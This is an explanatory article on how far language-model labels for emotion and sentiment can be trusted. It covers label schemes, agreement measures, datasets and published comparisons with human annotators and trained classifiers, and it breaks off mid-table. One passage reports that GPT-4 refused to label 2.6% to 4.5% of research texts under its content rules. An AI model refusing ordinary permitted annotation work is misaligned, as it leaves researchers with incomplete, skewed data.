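# Language models as annotators of emotion and sentiment: how far their labels can be trusted

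## What emotion and sentiment labels are, and how agreement is measured

Sentiment analysis and emotion annotation are closely related ways of recording the feeling in a piece of text. An annotator reads a product review, a tweet or a sentence from a novel and gives it a label, such as "negative", "anger" or a number on a scale from unpleasant to pleasant. Companies use these labels to sort customer feedback, and researchers in public health and politics use them to follow the mood of large numbers of posts. For most of the field's history, the annotators were paid people or small programs trained on those people's labels. Since about 2023, many projects have instead used large language models, general-purpose systems such as GPT-4 or Claude that take instructions in ordinary prose. How far the results can be trusted depends on the models, but also on what the labels mean and how well people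 agree on them.

### Polarity, categories and scales

Sentiment, the coarsest scheme, labels a text's polarity as positive, negative or neutral. Some projects use a score instead. *SemEval-2018 Task 1* (Mohammad, Bravo-Marquez and colleagues, 2018) describes a competition in which 75 teams built systems to detect feeling in tweets. It gave each tweet a score between 0 and 1, then divided that range into seven classes, from very negative to very positive.

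An emotion label is a category from a fixed list. Many lists are based on the six basic emotions that the psychologist Paul Ekman proposed (joy, anger, fear, sadness, disgust and surprise). But psychologists have never agreed on one set, and dataset builders add and drop categories to suit their texts.

Instead of naming an emotion, annotators can score it on valence, arousal and dominance. Valence is pleasantness, arousal runs from calm to excited, and dominance is how much control a person seems to have over the situation. Anger and fear, for example, are both unpleasant and agitated, and differ mostly in dominance. *EmoBank* (Buechel and Hahn, 2022) treats valence as the counterpart of polarity, so a sentiment label is roughly a valence score reduced to three categories.

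Take an invented post: "The council has finally fixed our street light. It only took three years." One reader hears a relieved neighbour and another hears sarcasm. Here is how each might label it, using the category lists of two datasets described below (the numbers are only illustrative):

| Scheme | Heard as relief | Heard as sarcasm |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | positive | negative |
| 7 emotions, no neutral (ISEAR) | joy | anger |
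| 27 emotions plus neutral (GoEmotions) | relief | annoyance, perhaps amusement |
| Valence, arousal, dominance, each 1 to 5 | 3.8, 2.4, 3.2 | 2.2, 3.1, 2.5 |

Neither reader has misread the words. The label also depends on the list of options. The relieved reader can pick "relief" on the long list but must choose "joy" on the short one, which is a different claim about the writer. If five raters score the valence 2, 2, 3, 4 and 4, the average is 3.0, the same score a neutral text would get.

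Converting labels from one scheme to another loses some information. *ISBC* (2026), a study of text embeddings that reuses GoEmotions, lists twelve of the GoEmotions categories as positive, eleven as negative and four (confusion, curiosity, realization and surprise) as ambiguous. Buechel and Hahn converted in the opposite direction, training a simple program to predict scores for Ekman's six emotions from the valence, arousal and dominance ratings of news headlines. Its predictions correlated with the human scores at 0.52 on average, close to the 0.54 correlation among the human annotators. The correlation was 0.78 for joy but only 0.17 for surprise, presumably because a surprise can be pleasant or unpleasant.

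### People, dedicated classifiers and prompted models

Human annotation is usually crowd work. *GoEmotions* (Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues, 2020) used 82 raters, all native English speakers from India. Three of them read each Reddit comment, without seeing its author or the forum it came from, and ticked every emotion they were reasonably confident the writer had expressed. If no two of the three shared a label, two more raters labelled the comment. Crowd work also has to be screened for unreliable answers. Mohammad and colleagues labelled about 5% of their tweets themselves, mixed these in with the rest, and discarded all the work of anyone who got fewer than 70% of them right. Buechel and Hahn found suspiciously many ratings of 1 on all three scales at once and deleted all of them, about a tenth of the total.

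A dedicated classifier is a smaller model that learns one labelling task from examples. The usual starting point is BERT, a neural network that Google researchers first trained to fill in missing words in a large body of text. This training lets BERT turn a sentence into a string of numbers that reflects much of its meaning, but BERT needs further training to produce emotion labels. Demszky and colleagues did this by fine-tuning it. They added a layer with an output between 0 and 1 for each of their 28 labels, fed in comments that people had labelled, measured how far the outputs were from the human labels, and adjusted the network's weights a little at a time to reduce the error. About four passes through the training data were enough; with more, the network began to fit quirks of the training comments. RoBERTa is a version of BERT pre-trained for longer on more text, and it is fine-tuned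 in the same way. A classifier trained this way can only give labels from its list, so changing the list requires new training.

A model annotator, meaning a general-purpose language model with a prompt, needs no such training. Researchers call the set-up zero-shot when the prompt contains instructions but no labelled examples. In *Rethinking Emotion Annotations in the Era of Large Language Models*, Niu, El-Tawil and colleagues (2024) told GPT-4, in essence, to name each emotion from a list that the writer of a text clearly expresses, to answer "neutral" if there are none, and to return only the labels. Moving from eleven categories to 28 requires editing only one line of the prompt. Prompts for numerical scales differ only slightly. In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told their models to return three numbers between 1 and 5.

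Niu and colleagues ran into small practical problems. They had to repeat the query when a reply was in the wrong format, and GPT-4 refused to label between 2.6% and 4.5% of the texts, depending on the dataset, under its rules on harmful or sensitive content. Niu and colleagues left those texts out, which probably removed some of the angriest ones.

BERT and GPT are both transformers, a type of neural network, and researchers can fine-tune either one. The important difference is whether the researcher trains the model on the labelling task or describes the task to it.

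### Four datasets

Most of the evidence on model annotators comes from a handful of English datasets, and four of them turn up again and again.

| Dataset | Texts | Labels | Where the labels come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISEAR | about 7,700 descriptions of an emotional experience | 7 emotions, one per text | the emotion that researchers asked the writer to recall |
| SemEval-2018 | 10,983 tweets | 11 emotions or neutral, several allowed | usually seven crowd workers per tweet |
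| GoEmotions | about 58,000 Reddit comments | 27 emotions plus neutral, several allowed | three or five raters per comment |
| EmoBank | 10,062 sentences from news, fiction, letters, blogs and other genres | valence, arousal and dominance, 1 to 5 | five crowd workers per sentence, for writer and reader separately |

The labels in ISEAR come from the people who wrote the texts, whereas in the other three datasets someone else read each text and judged it. In the study behind ISEAR, which Scherer describes in *Profiles of Emotion-antecedent Appraisal*, 2,921 people in 37 countries recalled occasions when they had felt joy, sadness, fear, anger, disgust, shame or guilt. A text can therefore be labelled "shame" even if no reader would find shame in the words.

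None of the four is a fair sample of ordinary writing. Mohammad and colleagues found their tweets by searching for emoji and words such as "mad", "frustrated" and "furious", and only 2.7% of the English tweets were labelled neutral. Demszky and colleagues excluded any forum where more than 30% of the comments looked neutral. A company that uses a model to label its support messages will have a different mix of emotional and neutral text, and several of the measures below change with that mix.

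The gold label, the human label treated as correct in a test, also depends on how votes are combined. A majority vote is common, but the SemEval team kept an emotion if more than a quarter of the responses included it, so a tweet can count as angry even if five of its seven readers saw no anger. For their own experiments, Demszky and colleagues dropped every label that only one rater had chosen. This left about 7% of the comments with no label, and they removed those comments from the data, including the test set. These were likely among the hardest comments, so the standard GoEmotions test is probably easier than one that included them.

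### Scoring an annotator against gold labels

Accuracy is the share of texts on which an annotator's label matches the gold label. It is easy to understand, but it can be misleadingly high when one label is much more common than the others. Suppose that 80 of 100 posts are neutral, 10 express joy and 10 express anger. A program that labels every post "neutral" has an accuracy of 0.80, even though it misses all 20 posts that express emotion.

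Precision and recall look at one category at a time. Precision for anger is the share of the posts an annotator labelled "anger" that have anger as their gold label. Recall for anger is the share of the posts with anger as their gold label that the annotator found. An annotator can buy recall by calling everything angry, at the price of precision, so researchers usually combine the two in the F1 score, their harmonic mean:

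F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is closer to the lower of the two. Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for all categories, so a rare emotion counts as much as a common one. A program that labels every text neutral has a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 1 for neutral, so its F1 for that category is 0.89. Its F1 is 0 for both joy and anger, which brings its macro F1 down to 0.30.

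Demszky and colleagues trained a BERT classifier that reached a macro F1 of 0.46 on GoEmotions. Its F1 on individual labels ranged from 0.86 for gratitude to 0 for grief, a category about thirty times rarer than admiration. When they merged the 28 labels into positive, negative, ambiguous and neutral, the same kind of model scored 0.69. A model's score on one label list is therefore a poor guide to its score on another. Later classifiers have improved on the original 0.46. For example, *Emo Pillars* (2025) reports 0.55 for a RoBERTa model with extra training on emotion data.

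Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, points out that two different formulas are called macro F1. The more common one is the average just described. The other averages precision and recall separately over all categories, then takes the harmonic mean of the two averages. *Macro F1 and Macro F1* (2019) proves that the results can differ by as much as 0.5. The difference is small for the GoEmotions BERT, whose average precision of 0.40 and average recall of 0.63 give 0.49 by the second formula instead of 0.46. That is still enough to reverse the ranking of two models with close scores if their developers used different formulas.

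When a text can have several labels, an answer can be partly right. Mohammad and colleagues scored the entries in their competition with the Jaccard index, which is the number of labels two sets share divided by the number of distinct labels across both sets. For example, an answer of "joy" scores 0.5 when the gold labels are "joy" and "love".

### Agreement beyond chance

Two annotators can be compared in the same way without declaring either of them correct. The simplest figure is the percentage of texts on which they agree, and it has the same weakness as accuracy: if nearly everything is neutral, two people who barely read the posts will agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

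kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two annotators label 100 posts as "neutral" or "emotional". Each labels 80 posts neutral, and they agree on 84. If they had assigned labels at random in those proportions, they would be expected to agree on "neutral" for 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of the posts and on "emotional" for 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Chance agreement is therefore 0.68, and kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.50, which means their agreement is halfway between chance and perfect. If each had labeled only 50 posts neutral, chance agreement would be 0.50, and the same 84 agreements would give a kappa of 0.68.

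Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

In the example, alpha is 0.5025. For two annotators with simple categories and no missing labels, alpha and kappa are close but not identical, because alpha calculates chance agreement from both annotators' labels pooled together. The gap grows when one annotator uses a label much more than the other. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to these measures, nevertheless calls the two mathematically equivalent in this case. Alpha's main advantage is that it works with any number of annotators, allows for missing labels, and lets a researcher treat some disagreements as worse than others. If disagreements are weighted by squared distance on a scale of negative, neutral and positive, one between positive and negative counts four times as much as one between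 positive and neutral.

For numerical ratings, researchers mostly use correlation and the average size of the error. They need both, since an annotator who always scores one point too high still correlates perfectly with everyone else. Buechel and Hahn compared each EmoBank rater with the average rating. When raters judged the feeling a text would evoke in a reader, the correlations were 0.74 for valence, 0.60 for arousal and 0.57 for dominance. True agreement is somewhat lower, because each average includes the rater's own score.

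People disagree a great deal about emotion by any of these measures. Inoshita and colleagues examined the individual votes in GoEmotions and found that all annotators chose the same emotion for only 13.6% of the texts. No two annotators shared a label for 6.3%, and the remaining 80% fell somewhere in between. Demszky and colleagues report a higher figure, 31%, but they use a looser test that counts a comment if at least three raters share a label, regardless of what other labels they chose. Some of this disagreement may be information about the text rather than a result of carelessness.

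Agreement varies widely between emotions. In GoEmotions, kappa was 0.75 for gratitude, 0.31 for anger, 0.19 for annoyance and 0.10 for grief. Demszky and colleagues connect this with vocabulary, since grateful people tend to write "thanks", while nervousness and grief have few words of their own and need more context. The SemEval tweets show why the correction for chance matters. Pairs of annotators agreed 83% of the time on whether an emotion applied, yet Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two annotators, was 0.21. Most tweets lack most of the emotions, so much of the agreement was that an emotion was absent. News headlines are harder still. In *GoodNewsEveryone* (2019), agreement was 0.34 on whether a headline was emotional at all and 0.09 on which emotion dominated.

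Measured agreement is lower when annotators choose from a longer list of labels. Niu and colleagues gave the same GoEmotions comments to separate groups of people, one choosing from 11 labels and another from 30. The average Jaccard index between two annotators was 0.29 with the short list and 0.20 with the long one. But annotators with the short list felt restricted by their options on a third of the comments, compared with 12% for those with the long list. Some of the higher agreement came from having fewer ways to differ, and the short list made the annotators' descriptions less precise.

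### Reliability and validity

A label is reliable if another annotator, or the same annotator on another day, would choose it again. Annotators sometimes disagree with their own earlier labels. In *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016), annotators who labeled the same tweets containing emoji twice agreed with their own earlier sentiment labels at an alpha of 0.54, slightly below their agreement with one another. For the Spanish tweets in that set, self-agreement was 0.25. The paper treats the lower self-agreement as an anomaly, since in all its other datasets annotators agreed with themselves more than with one another.

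Language models can score the same texts very consistently. In *Reproducibility is not construct validity* (2026), researchers had a model score texts in five independent passes and obtained intraclass correlations above 0.99, meaning that almost all the variation in scores came from differences between texts rather than between passes. They caution that this consistency does not establish that the scores are valid.

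Validity, or construct validity in full, is the extent to which a measurement captures what it is supposed to capture. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) borrows an account of how it can fail from the social sciences. A researcher begins with a broad everyday concept such as anger, narrows it to a definition, and then turns the definition into a procedure that yields labels. Demszky and colleagues, for example, defined anger as "a strong feeling of displeasure or antagonism", put milder cases in a separate category, annoyance, and gave raters a box to tick for each. Some of the concept's meaning can be lost at either step. Prompted models add a further risk, which *The signal is the ceiling* (2026) takes from earlier work on codebooks. If the researcher's definition departs from the usual sense of a word, the model may still label by the usual sense. Its labels would then be consistent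 but would measure a different concept from the one in the instructions.

High agreement doesn't show that labels are correct, whether the annotators are people or models. James notes that it can result from oversimplified guidelines as well as from a clear phenomenon. A rule that labels every post containing "thanks" as gratitude is perfectly reliable and would do fairly well on GoEmotions, but it would always mislabel "thanks for nothing" as gratitude.

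Evidence that labels are valid has to come from outside the labels. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) lists the usual kinds of evidence, including whether a measure correlates with other measures of the same thing but not with measures of other things, and whether it predicts what it should. Most tests of model annotators use gold labels as the outside evidence, so they can be no more valid than the human judgements behind those labels. ISEAR's labels are based on the writer's own memory of an event, and GoEmotions' labels on the impressions of three to five strangers who saw a single comment without context.

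## How accurate model labels are against dedicated classifiers and human annotators

In 2023, Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli published *ChatGPT outperforms crowd workers for text-annotation tasks*. The same year, *ChatGPT: Jack of all trades, master of none*, by Kocoń and colleagues, tested ChatGPT on 25 tasks, including emotion recognition, and found that it did worse than the best specialised models, with a larger gap on harder tasks. These findings are compatible, because an annotator can be more accurate than crowd workers and still less accurate than a classifier trained for the task. The models tested are long out of date, but later studies still disagree, and much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the model is compared with, which texts are used and how the gold labels were made.

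### Sentiment

Polarity is the easiest case. El Assadi, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *HUME*, ran people, language models and trained classifiers on the same small samples from public datasets. Each classifier was a simple program trained on labelled examples, with an embedding model to turn the texts into numbers. These are the accuracies, in percent, on the sentiment and emotion tasks:

| Task | Texts | People | GPT-5 | Best trained classifier |
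|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual sentiment, English | 40 | 77.5 | 100.0 | 95.5 |
| Multilingual sentiment, Arabic | 40 | 95.0 | 92.5 | 77.5 |
| Multilingual sentiment, Norwegian | 40 | 85.0 | 92.5 | 75.0 |
| Multilingual sentiment, Russian | 40 | 92.5 | 87.5 | 81.3 |
| Tweet sentiment, English | 45 | 84.4 | 68.9 | 90.9 |
| Emotion, English | 48 | 45.8 | 37.5 | 75.4 |

Averaged over these tasks and one on toxic comments, GPT-5 scored 78.9% and the people 79.1%. On the English tasks, though, the gaps were wide, with GPT-5 ahead on some and the people ahead on others.

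The test sets are so small that each text is worth more than two percentage points. On English sentiment, GPT-5 labeled all 40 texts correctly and people labeled 31 correctly. On tweets, GPT-5 got 31 of 45 right and people got 38. El Assadi and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 71.2% to 92.3% for the human score on tweets. The same formula gives about 54% to 80% for GPT-5, which overlaps the human range, so another 45 tweets might have brought the scores much closer together. GPT-5's 100% on English sentiment is harder to attribute to chance, since the human interval on that task ends at 87.7%.

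The human scores also have problems. Two people labelled each English task and one person labelled each of the others. All were co-authors of the paper who work in language technology. The two annotators agreed on only 62% of the tweets. If both had matched the gold label on 84% of the tweets, which is the published human score, they would have agreed on at least 69%, so at least one of them scored lower than that.

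All nine language models, including GPT-5, did badly on the tweets, scoring between 65.6% and 75.6%, although each scored at least 93% on the other English set. The models probably apply the labels differently from the dataset's annotators, most likely when deciding which tweets are neutral. "Neutral" is an option for the tweets but not for the multilingual texts, which can only be labeled positive or negative.

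In the other three languages, GPT-5 stayed within three texts of the human score, while the trained classifiers scored at least 10 points below the human annotators. Mistral Small, an open model, did less well than GPT-5, scoring only 64.0% in Russian, where many of the texts are press releases with no obvious sentiment.

Specialised text gives a trained classifier more room to show its worth. Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *FINSENTLLM*, tested two OpenAI models on Financial PhraseBank, a collection of sentences from financial news. Between five and eight experts judged each sentence positive, negative or neutral, and the collection comes in four versions that differ in how many of the experts had to agree. Accuracy in percent was as follows:

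| Annotator | At least 50% agree | At least 66% | At least 75% | All agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, zero-shot | 82.9 | 87.0 | 91.2 | 95.2 |
| GPT-5, zero-shot | 80.7 | 84.6 | 88.4 | 93.5 |
| RoBERTa trained on tweets | 66.6 | 68.6 | 70.5 | 70.5 |
| FinBERT, trained on financial text | 88.9 | 91.8 | 94.7 | 97.2 |
| Trained combination | 91.0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 98.5 |

GPT-4o mini's accuracy rises twelve points from left to right only because the sentences that experts disagreed on were removed; the model is the same. A sentiment accuracy figure means little unless the reader knows whether hard cases were excluded.

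FinBERT beat both OpenAI models at every level, but its scores may be inflated. The best-known version of FinBERT was trained on labels from Financial PhraseBank, so if Zhang and colleagues used that version, its training data included many of the test sentences. GPT-5 scored about two points below the older and smaller GPT-4o mini, which shows that a newer model is not automatically a better annotator. Zhang and colleagues speculate that GPT-5's strength with long, complex texts may not carry over to short ones.

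The method in the last row combines the outputs of FinBERT and the tweet classifier with some hand-written patterns, such as "loss narrowed", and a small program uses them to choose the final label. Zhang and colleagues call the method training-free because they do not retrain FinBERT or the tweet classifier. But the small program is trained on the dataset's own labels, an advantage the prompted models lacked.

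Zhang and colleagues' highest figure, 98.2% on all four versions merged, is probably too high. A sentence on which every expert agreed appears in all four versions, so copies of it can end up in both the training and test data. The two kinds of final classifier they tried score within 0.3 points of each other on each separate version. On the merged data, the set of decision trees, which is better at memorising, rises to 98.2%, while the simpler classifier stays at 94.2%.

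GPT-5 looks better on financial tweets. In *Cross-Cultural Transfer of Emoji Semantics and Sentiment in Financial Social Media* (2026), three people and GPT-5 separately judged the market outlook of 2,700 tweets in English, Spanish, Japanese and Turkish, using two labels. GPT-5's agreement with the majority of the three people was 0.80, while agreement between pairs of people was 0.67 to 0.71. The paper presents this as near-human reliability, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. The majority label is less noisy than one person's label, so an annotator who broadly agrees with the group will match the majority more often than they match a single member. If the figures are raw percentages, pairwise agreement of 0.69 implies that each person matched the majority about 84% of the time, partly because their own vote counts towards it. By that measure, GPT-5 did about as well as a person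 or slightly worse.

### Intensity, sarcasm and named emotions

Bojić, Zagovora and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing large language models and human annotators in latent content analysis*, compared human and model ratings of sentiment, two harder qualities (emotional intensity and sarcasm), and political leaning. In 2024 they asked 33 people, most of them academics with doctorates, and eight model set-ups to rate 25 sentences for each quality on a scale from 1 to 5. The models included GPT-4, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1.

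On sentiment, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.95 both among the people and among the models, and their average ratings were almost identical, at 3.19 and 3.22. This is less impressive than it sounds, because Bojić and colleagues wrote or adapted the sentences to cover the scale, and sentences like "I hate everything about this product" are hard to misread. The study also has no gold labels. It compares average ratings, so a model could match the human average while rating some sentences too high and others too low.

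For emotional intensity, agreement among people fell to 0.65, while agreement among the models was still 0.85. The models also rated the sentences as less intense, averaging 3.19 against 3.44 for people. Bojić and colleagues conclude that human expertise remains essential for judging intensity. Their conclusion fits some models better than others, since GPT-3.5 averaged 3.00 but GPT-4 averaged 3.43, almost the same as people.

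Agreement on sarcasm was low among both humans and models, with an alpha of 0.25 in each group. The models' average ratings ranged from 3.19 for Gemini to 4.36 for GPT-4. One of the test sentences was "You've really outdone yourself this time", which is praise or mockery depending on what the other person has just done. Without that context there is no right answer, so the low agreement may have as much to do with the sentences as with the annotators.

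Named emotions raise the same problem in a sharper form. On HUME's Emotion task, which offers six labels, people matched the gold label on 22 of 48 texts and GPT-5 on 18. GPT-5's 37.5% lies well inside the human confidence interval of 32.6% to 59.7%, and the best of the nine language models, Mistral Small, reached only 43.1%. The best trained classifier scored 75.4%. (The text of *HUME* gives 87.1% for this, but that is the same classifier's average over the four English tasks.)

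Much of this is due to how the gold labels were made. The dataset comes from Saravia and colleagues' *CARER* (2018), which collected tweets through emotion hashtags and used the hashtag at the end of each tweet as its label. No reader judged whether the words expressed that emotion, and an annotator in a test like HUME sees the text without the hashtag. El Assadi and colleagues found some strange labels, such as "joy" for a text that begins "i feel very cheated since i am supporting the family" and "surprise" for "i feel shame in a strange way".

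The labels can't be random, or no classifier could reach 75%, so they must contain some pattern that a program can learn from examples. But careful readers who know only the text and the names of the six emotions mostly can't reproduce that pattern, and neither can language models. The pattern therefore seems to reflect this dataset more than the ordinary meaning of "joy" or "surprise". El Assadi and colleagues take much the same view, that high scores here reflect "consistent reproduction of arbitrary majority label patterns". The two human annotators agreed with each other on only 52% of the texts, with a kappa of 0.39.

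GPT-5's low score on this task is weak evidence that it labels emotions badly, whether or not the classifier found real signs of the writers' feelings that readers miss. The writers knew how they felt, so the classifier could in principle have found such signs, but examples like the cheated breadwinner count against this. Labels from writers do have their uses, as in ISEAR. Evaluators who see the labels side by side have sometimes preferred GPT-4's to the human ones.

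El Assadi and colleagues propose rewriting or retiring any test on which kappa between human annotators falls below 0.4. That would remove the worst datasets, but it seems too strict for emotion. Anger and annoyance in GoEmotions would both fail, and researchers would be left with only high-agreement categories such as gratitude. El Assadi and colleagues acknowledge that some disagreement is natural variation in judgement.

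### Opinion targets, evaluative language and hate speech

*Large Language Models as Automatic Annotators and Annotation Adjudicators* (Negi, Waskow and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can identify what a reviewer liked or disliked. From the sentence "moules were excellent, lobster ravioli was very salty", the annotator has to produce two triplets of target, opinion phrase and polarity, (moules, excellent, positive) and (lobster ravioli, salty, negative). A harder version adds a category for the target, such as food quality, and includes opinions whose target the writer never names. An answer counts as correct only if every part matches the gold label, so "very salty" instead of "salty" would be a mistake.

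Negi and colleagues used open models with roughly 4 to 32 billion parameters. They gave each model between 5 and 15 labelled examples in its prompt, so this was not a zero-shot test, and they combined the answers of three models by voting or by having one of the models adjudicate. The best F1 scores, in percent, were these:

| Task | Language models | Trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Triplets, laptop reviews | 47.8 | 62.5 |
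| Triplets, restaurant reviews (three sets) | 64.0 to 70.9 | 63.3 to 73.2 |
| With category, laptop reviews | 19.0 | 42.6 |
| With category, restaurant reviews | 40.5 | 60.6 |

On restaurant triplets, the language models score close to dedicated classifiers, and on one of the three sets they score higher by less than a point. That higher score is the best of about twenty configurations that Negi and colleagues tried on the set, so the result is better treated as a tie. Laptop reviews are much harder for the models, especially when they must choose among 112 categories, compared with 12 for restaurants.

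The models labeled polarity fairly well, with F1 scores of roughly 80 to 91 when scored on polarity alone. On laptop reviews, the best single model of the largest size scored 85 for polarity, 66 for the target, 73 for the opinion phrase and only 51 for getting both target and phrase right. Some of these errors come from matching an opinion with the wrong target. Others are probably about where a phrase begins and ends, a convention that a trained model can learn from thousands of examples but a prompted model has to infer from a handful. Many projects may accept the lower accuracy because the models cost at most 3.6 cents a sentence, compared with about 55 cents for one pass by a crowd worker. A stronger commercial model might do better.

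The task in *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues, 2026) requires some linguistic theory. Annotators decide whether each sentence in transcripts of TED talks expresses a feeling of the speaker (affect), an evaluation of a person's character or behaviour (judgement) or an evaluation of a thing (appreciation). These categories can be hard to tell apart. Two students disagreed about "I think it's been a weird 100 years", which one labelled appreciation and the other judgement.

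Twenty-four linguistics students annotated 22 talks after practising for a semester, and a senior researcher labelled 440 of the sentences as the gold standard. Three open models then labelled the same material. This is how well each group agreed with the researcher, measured by alpha:

| Annotators | Affect | Judgement | Appreciation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
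| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Mistral Large | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

The models beat the students in every column, but by less than it appears from the table. Each student figure is a single alpha for two students and the researcher together, so it also includes the students' disagreements with each other. None of the students was a native speaker of English, and Imamovic and colleagues attribute some of the errors to tiredness or lack of interest. The gold standard is one person's reading of sentences that can be read in several ways.

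The models' scores are not good in absolute terms either. The models found 84% to 90% of the affect sentences but only 16% to 22% of the judgement sentences, mostly because they labelled everything else as affect too. A researcher who used those labels to compare talks would overestimate how often speakers express feelings and underestimate how often they criticise people. Imamovic and colleagues conclude that neither the students' labels nor the models' are reliable enough to train a classifier on.

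Labelling hate speech in Bangla is quite different from labelling sentiment, but it shows how models handle overlapping categories in a language with relatively little training text. Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar (2026), in *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?*, had 17 models sort 5,000 comments into "offensive", "harassment", "violence", "harmful", "propaganda" and "not hateful". GPT-4o mini had an F1 of 42% on comments about politicians, and other models' scores were often similar. Scores rose when Hasan and colleagues shortened the list of labels. Dropping "offensive" helped most, which makes sense because a threat of violence is normally offensive too.

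None of the 17 models met the study's standard for a human-like annotator. That standard included an F1 and a kappa of at least 85%, which few pairs of people would reach on any task in this field, so the result is less damning than it sounds. All the models are old (GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.5, Llama 3), and the study didn't run a trained classifier on the same test. Some of the numbers are also hard to reconcile. One DeepSeek model has an F1 of about 44% on comments about women in the main test, but stays above 75% on the gender comments in a test of different prompts. The study is a reason to check a model before using it in Bangla, but it gives little evidence of how a current model would do.

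### Why a classifier does well on the dataset that trained it

Trained classifiers were more accurate than language models in most of the comparisons above that included one. This is partly because a classifier trained on a dataset also learns which topics and slang the texts contain, how common each label is, and the annotators' habits, including habits that no instruction mentions. This knowledge helps the classifier label test texts accurately when they come from the same source and the same annotators.

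Suppose that 100 comments could fairly count as either anger or annoyance, and that one dataset's raters labeled 80 of them annoyance. A classifier trained on that dataset will learn to label all such comments annoyance, so it will match 80 of the gold labels. A prompted model that has not been trained on these raters' labels and picks each emotion half the time will match about 50. The classifier scores 30 points higher because it has learned the raters' preference, not because it recognizes emotion better. On a second dataset, whose raters labeled 80 of 100 such comments anger, the same classifier will match only 20 gold labels, while the prompted model will still match about 50.

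The tweet-trained RoBERTa, a sentiment classifier like FinBERT, scored no higher than 71% on sentences from Financial PhraseBank. GPT-4o mini scored between 83% and 95% on the same sentences with no training on the task. RoBERTa had learned what counts as "negative" from Twitter users, but investors see a narrower loss as good news, even though "loss" is the only emotional word in the phrase.

*Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* is the most thorough comparison on unfamiliar data. Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues (2026) took ten datasets of social media posts and comments in English, German, Spanish, French and Italian, and reduced each one to four emotions: joy, sadness, anger and fear. They trained two multilingual classifiers on each dataset in turn and tested them on that dataset and on the others. They compared these classifiers with GPT-6 Luna (a general-purpose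 model from OpenAI), a smaller language model and three "decision models", which take a question with a fixed list of answers and return a probability for each answer instead of writing text.

The three best untrained systems, including GPT-6 Luna, averaged about one point of macro F1 below a classifier trained on the same dataset as the test, but 8 to 15 points above a classifier trained on a different dataset. They also scored about 6 points above the strongest public emotion classifier, which a company without its own labelled data might otherwise download.

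Trained classifiers do have an advantage on the datasets they were trained on, and on other datasets the ones in this test fall clearly behind the language models. It is less certain whether they are ahead even with that advantage. The test sets are small enough that the true gap could be 4 or 5 points, and results varied widely, with each side winning by as much as 22 points on single datasets. Fine-tuning won by a wide margin only on GoEmotions, the largest of the ten, which suggests that the advantage grows with the number of labelled examples. On datasets the classifiers were not trained on, the language models' lead over one of the two should carry over to new datasets, but Piccolo and colleagues could establish the lead over the other only for the datasets they tested.

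These were also fairly easy tests. Piccolo and colleagues removed neutral texts, surprise and disgust, and every text with more than one of the four emotions. GPT-6 Luna's near-parity on four labels therefore may not carry over to the 28 labels of GoEmotions, where the distinctions are finer and the raters' habits matter more. It also doesn't extend to every language model. Qwen3.5-2B, a small general-purpose model, scored ten points below a decision model of the same size.

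The closest thing to a current test of polarity labels is in Nepali. For *NEPSEE*, Baral, Nepal and Basnet (2026) collected sentences from tweets by politicians and journalists and had two people label each one independently. The labels were new, so they could not have been in any model's training data, as the labels in older public datasets might be. On a three-class test of 479 sentences, Claude Opus 5.5 reached a macro F1 of 0.896 in October 2026, and the best classifier trained on the dataset reached 0.877. With a test of this size, the difference could be due to chance.

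With five classes, from strongly negative to strongly positive, Claude led the classifiers in macro F1 by 0.838 to 0.734. Its lead comes from the two extreme categories, which the classifiers hardly learned because only 14 of the 2,235 training sentences had "strongly negative" as their sole label and only 43 had "strongly positive". In plain accuracy, Claude (86.2%) and the best classifier (86.3%) were almost equal. Performance on the extremes matters to anyone who needs to find furious posts, but the test set has only 18 sentences whose sole label is one of the two extremes, which is a weak basis for ranking the models.

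How many labelled examples a classifier needs depends on the task. One of the Nepali classifiers reached 0.833 on three classes with 224 training sentences. Imamovic and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 on about as many sentences from the TED talks. The model got better at detecting evaluative sentences, with F1 rising from 0.69 to 0.77, but its macro F1 on the three categories fell from 0.52 to 0.30. Some of that drop comes from a stricter set-up, in which a sentence could have several categories. A few hundred examples can be enough for a model to learn which sentences one group of annotators counts as neutral, but they do not seem to be enough for it to learn the distinction between these three categories, which students still struggle with after a semester.

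A badly set up classifier can also distort a comparison. Several Nepali versions of BERT have default settings that delete many of the script's vowel signs before the text reaches the model. When Baral and colleagues corrected this, their best classifier's score rose from 0.793 to 0.877. Had they missed it, Claude's lead over that classifier would have been ten points instead of two, and they might have reported a clear win for language models.

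Like the strictest version of Financial PhraseBank, *NEPSEE* leaves out the hard cases. Baral and colleagues removed 1,704 sentences because their two annotators disagreed about the polarity, and kept 3,189. Most disagreements were about whether a sentence was neutral. Of the sentences that one annotator labeled positive, the other labeled 47% as neutral.

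## Which human judgement counts as the right label

These comparisons all treat a human label as the right answer, and that label usually comes from people who judged a stranger's text. A researcher could instead ask the writer, or ask readers about their own reactions, and the same model would then get a different score.

### Four things a label can describe

Suppose a woman moves to a new city after a divorce. She is lonely and sleeping badly, but she doesn't want her friends to worry, so she posts: "New flat, new city, new me! Can't wait for the next chapter." A label for this invented post could describe any of four things:

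| Target | Question | Answer for this post |
|---|---|---|
| Felt emotion | What did the writer feel? | sadness, loneliness |
| Expressed emotion | What does the text express? | excitement |
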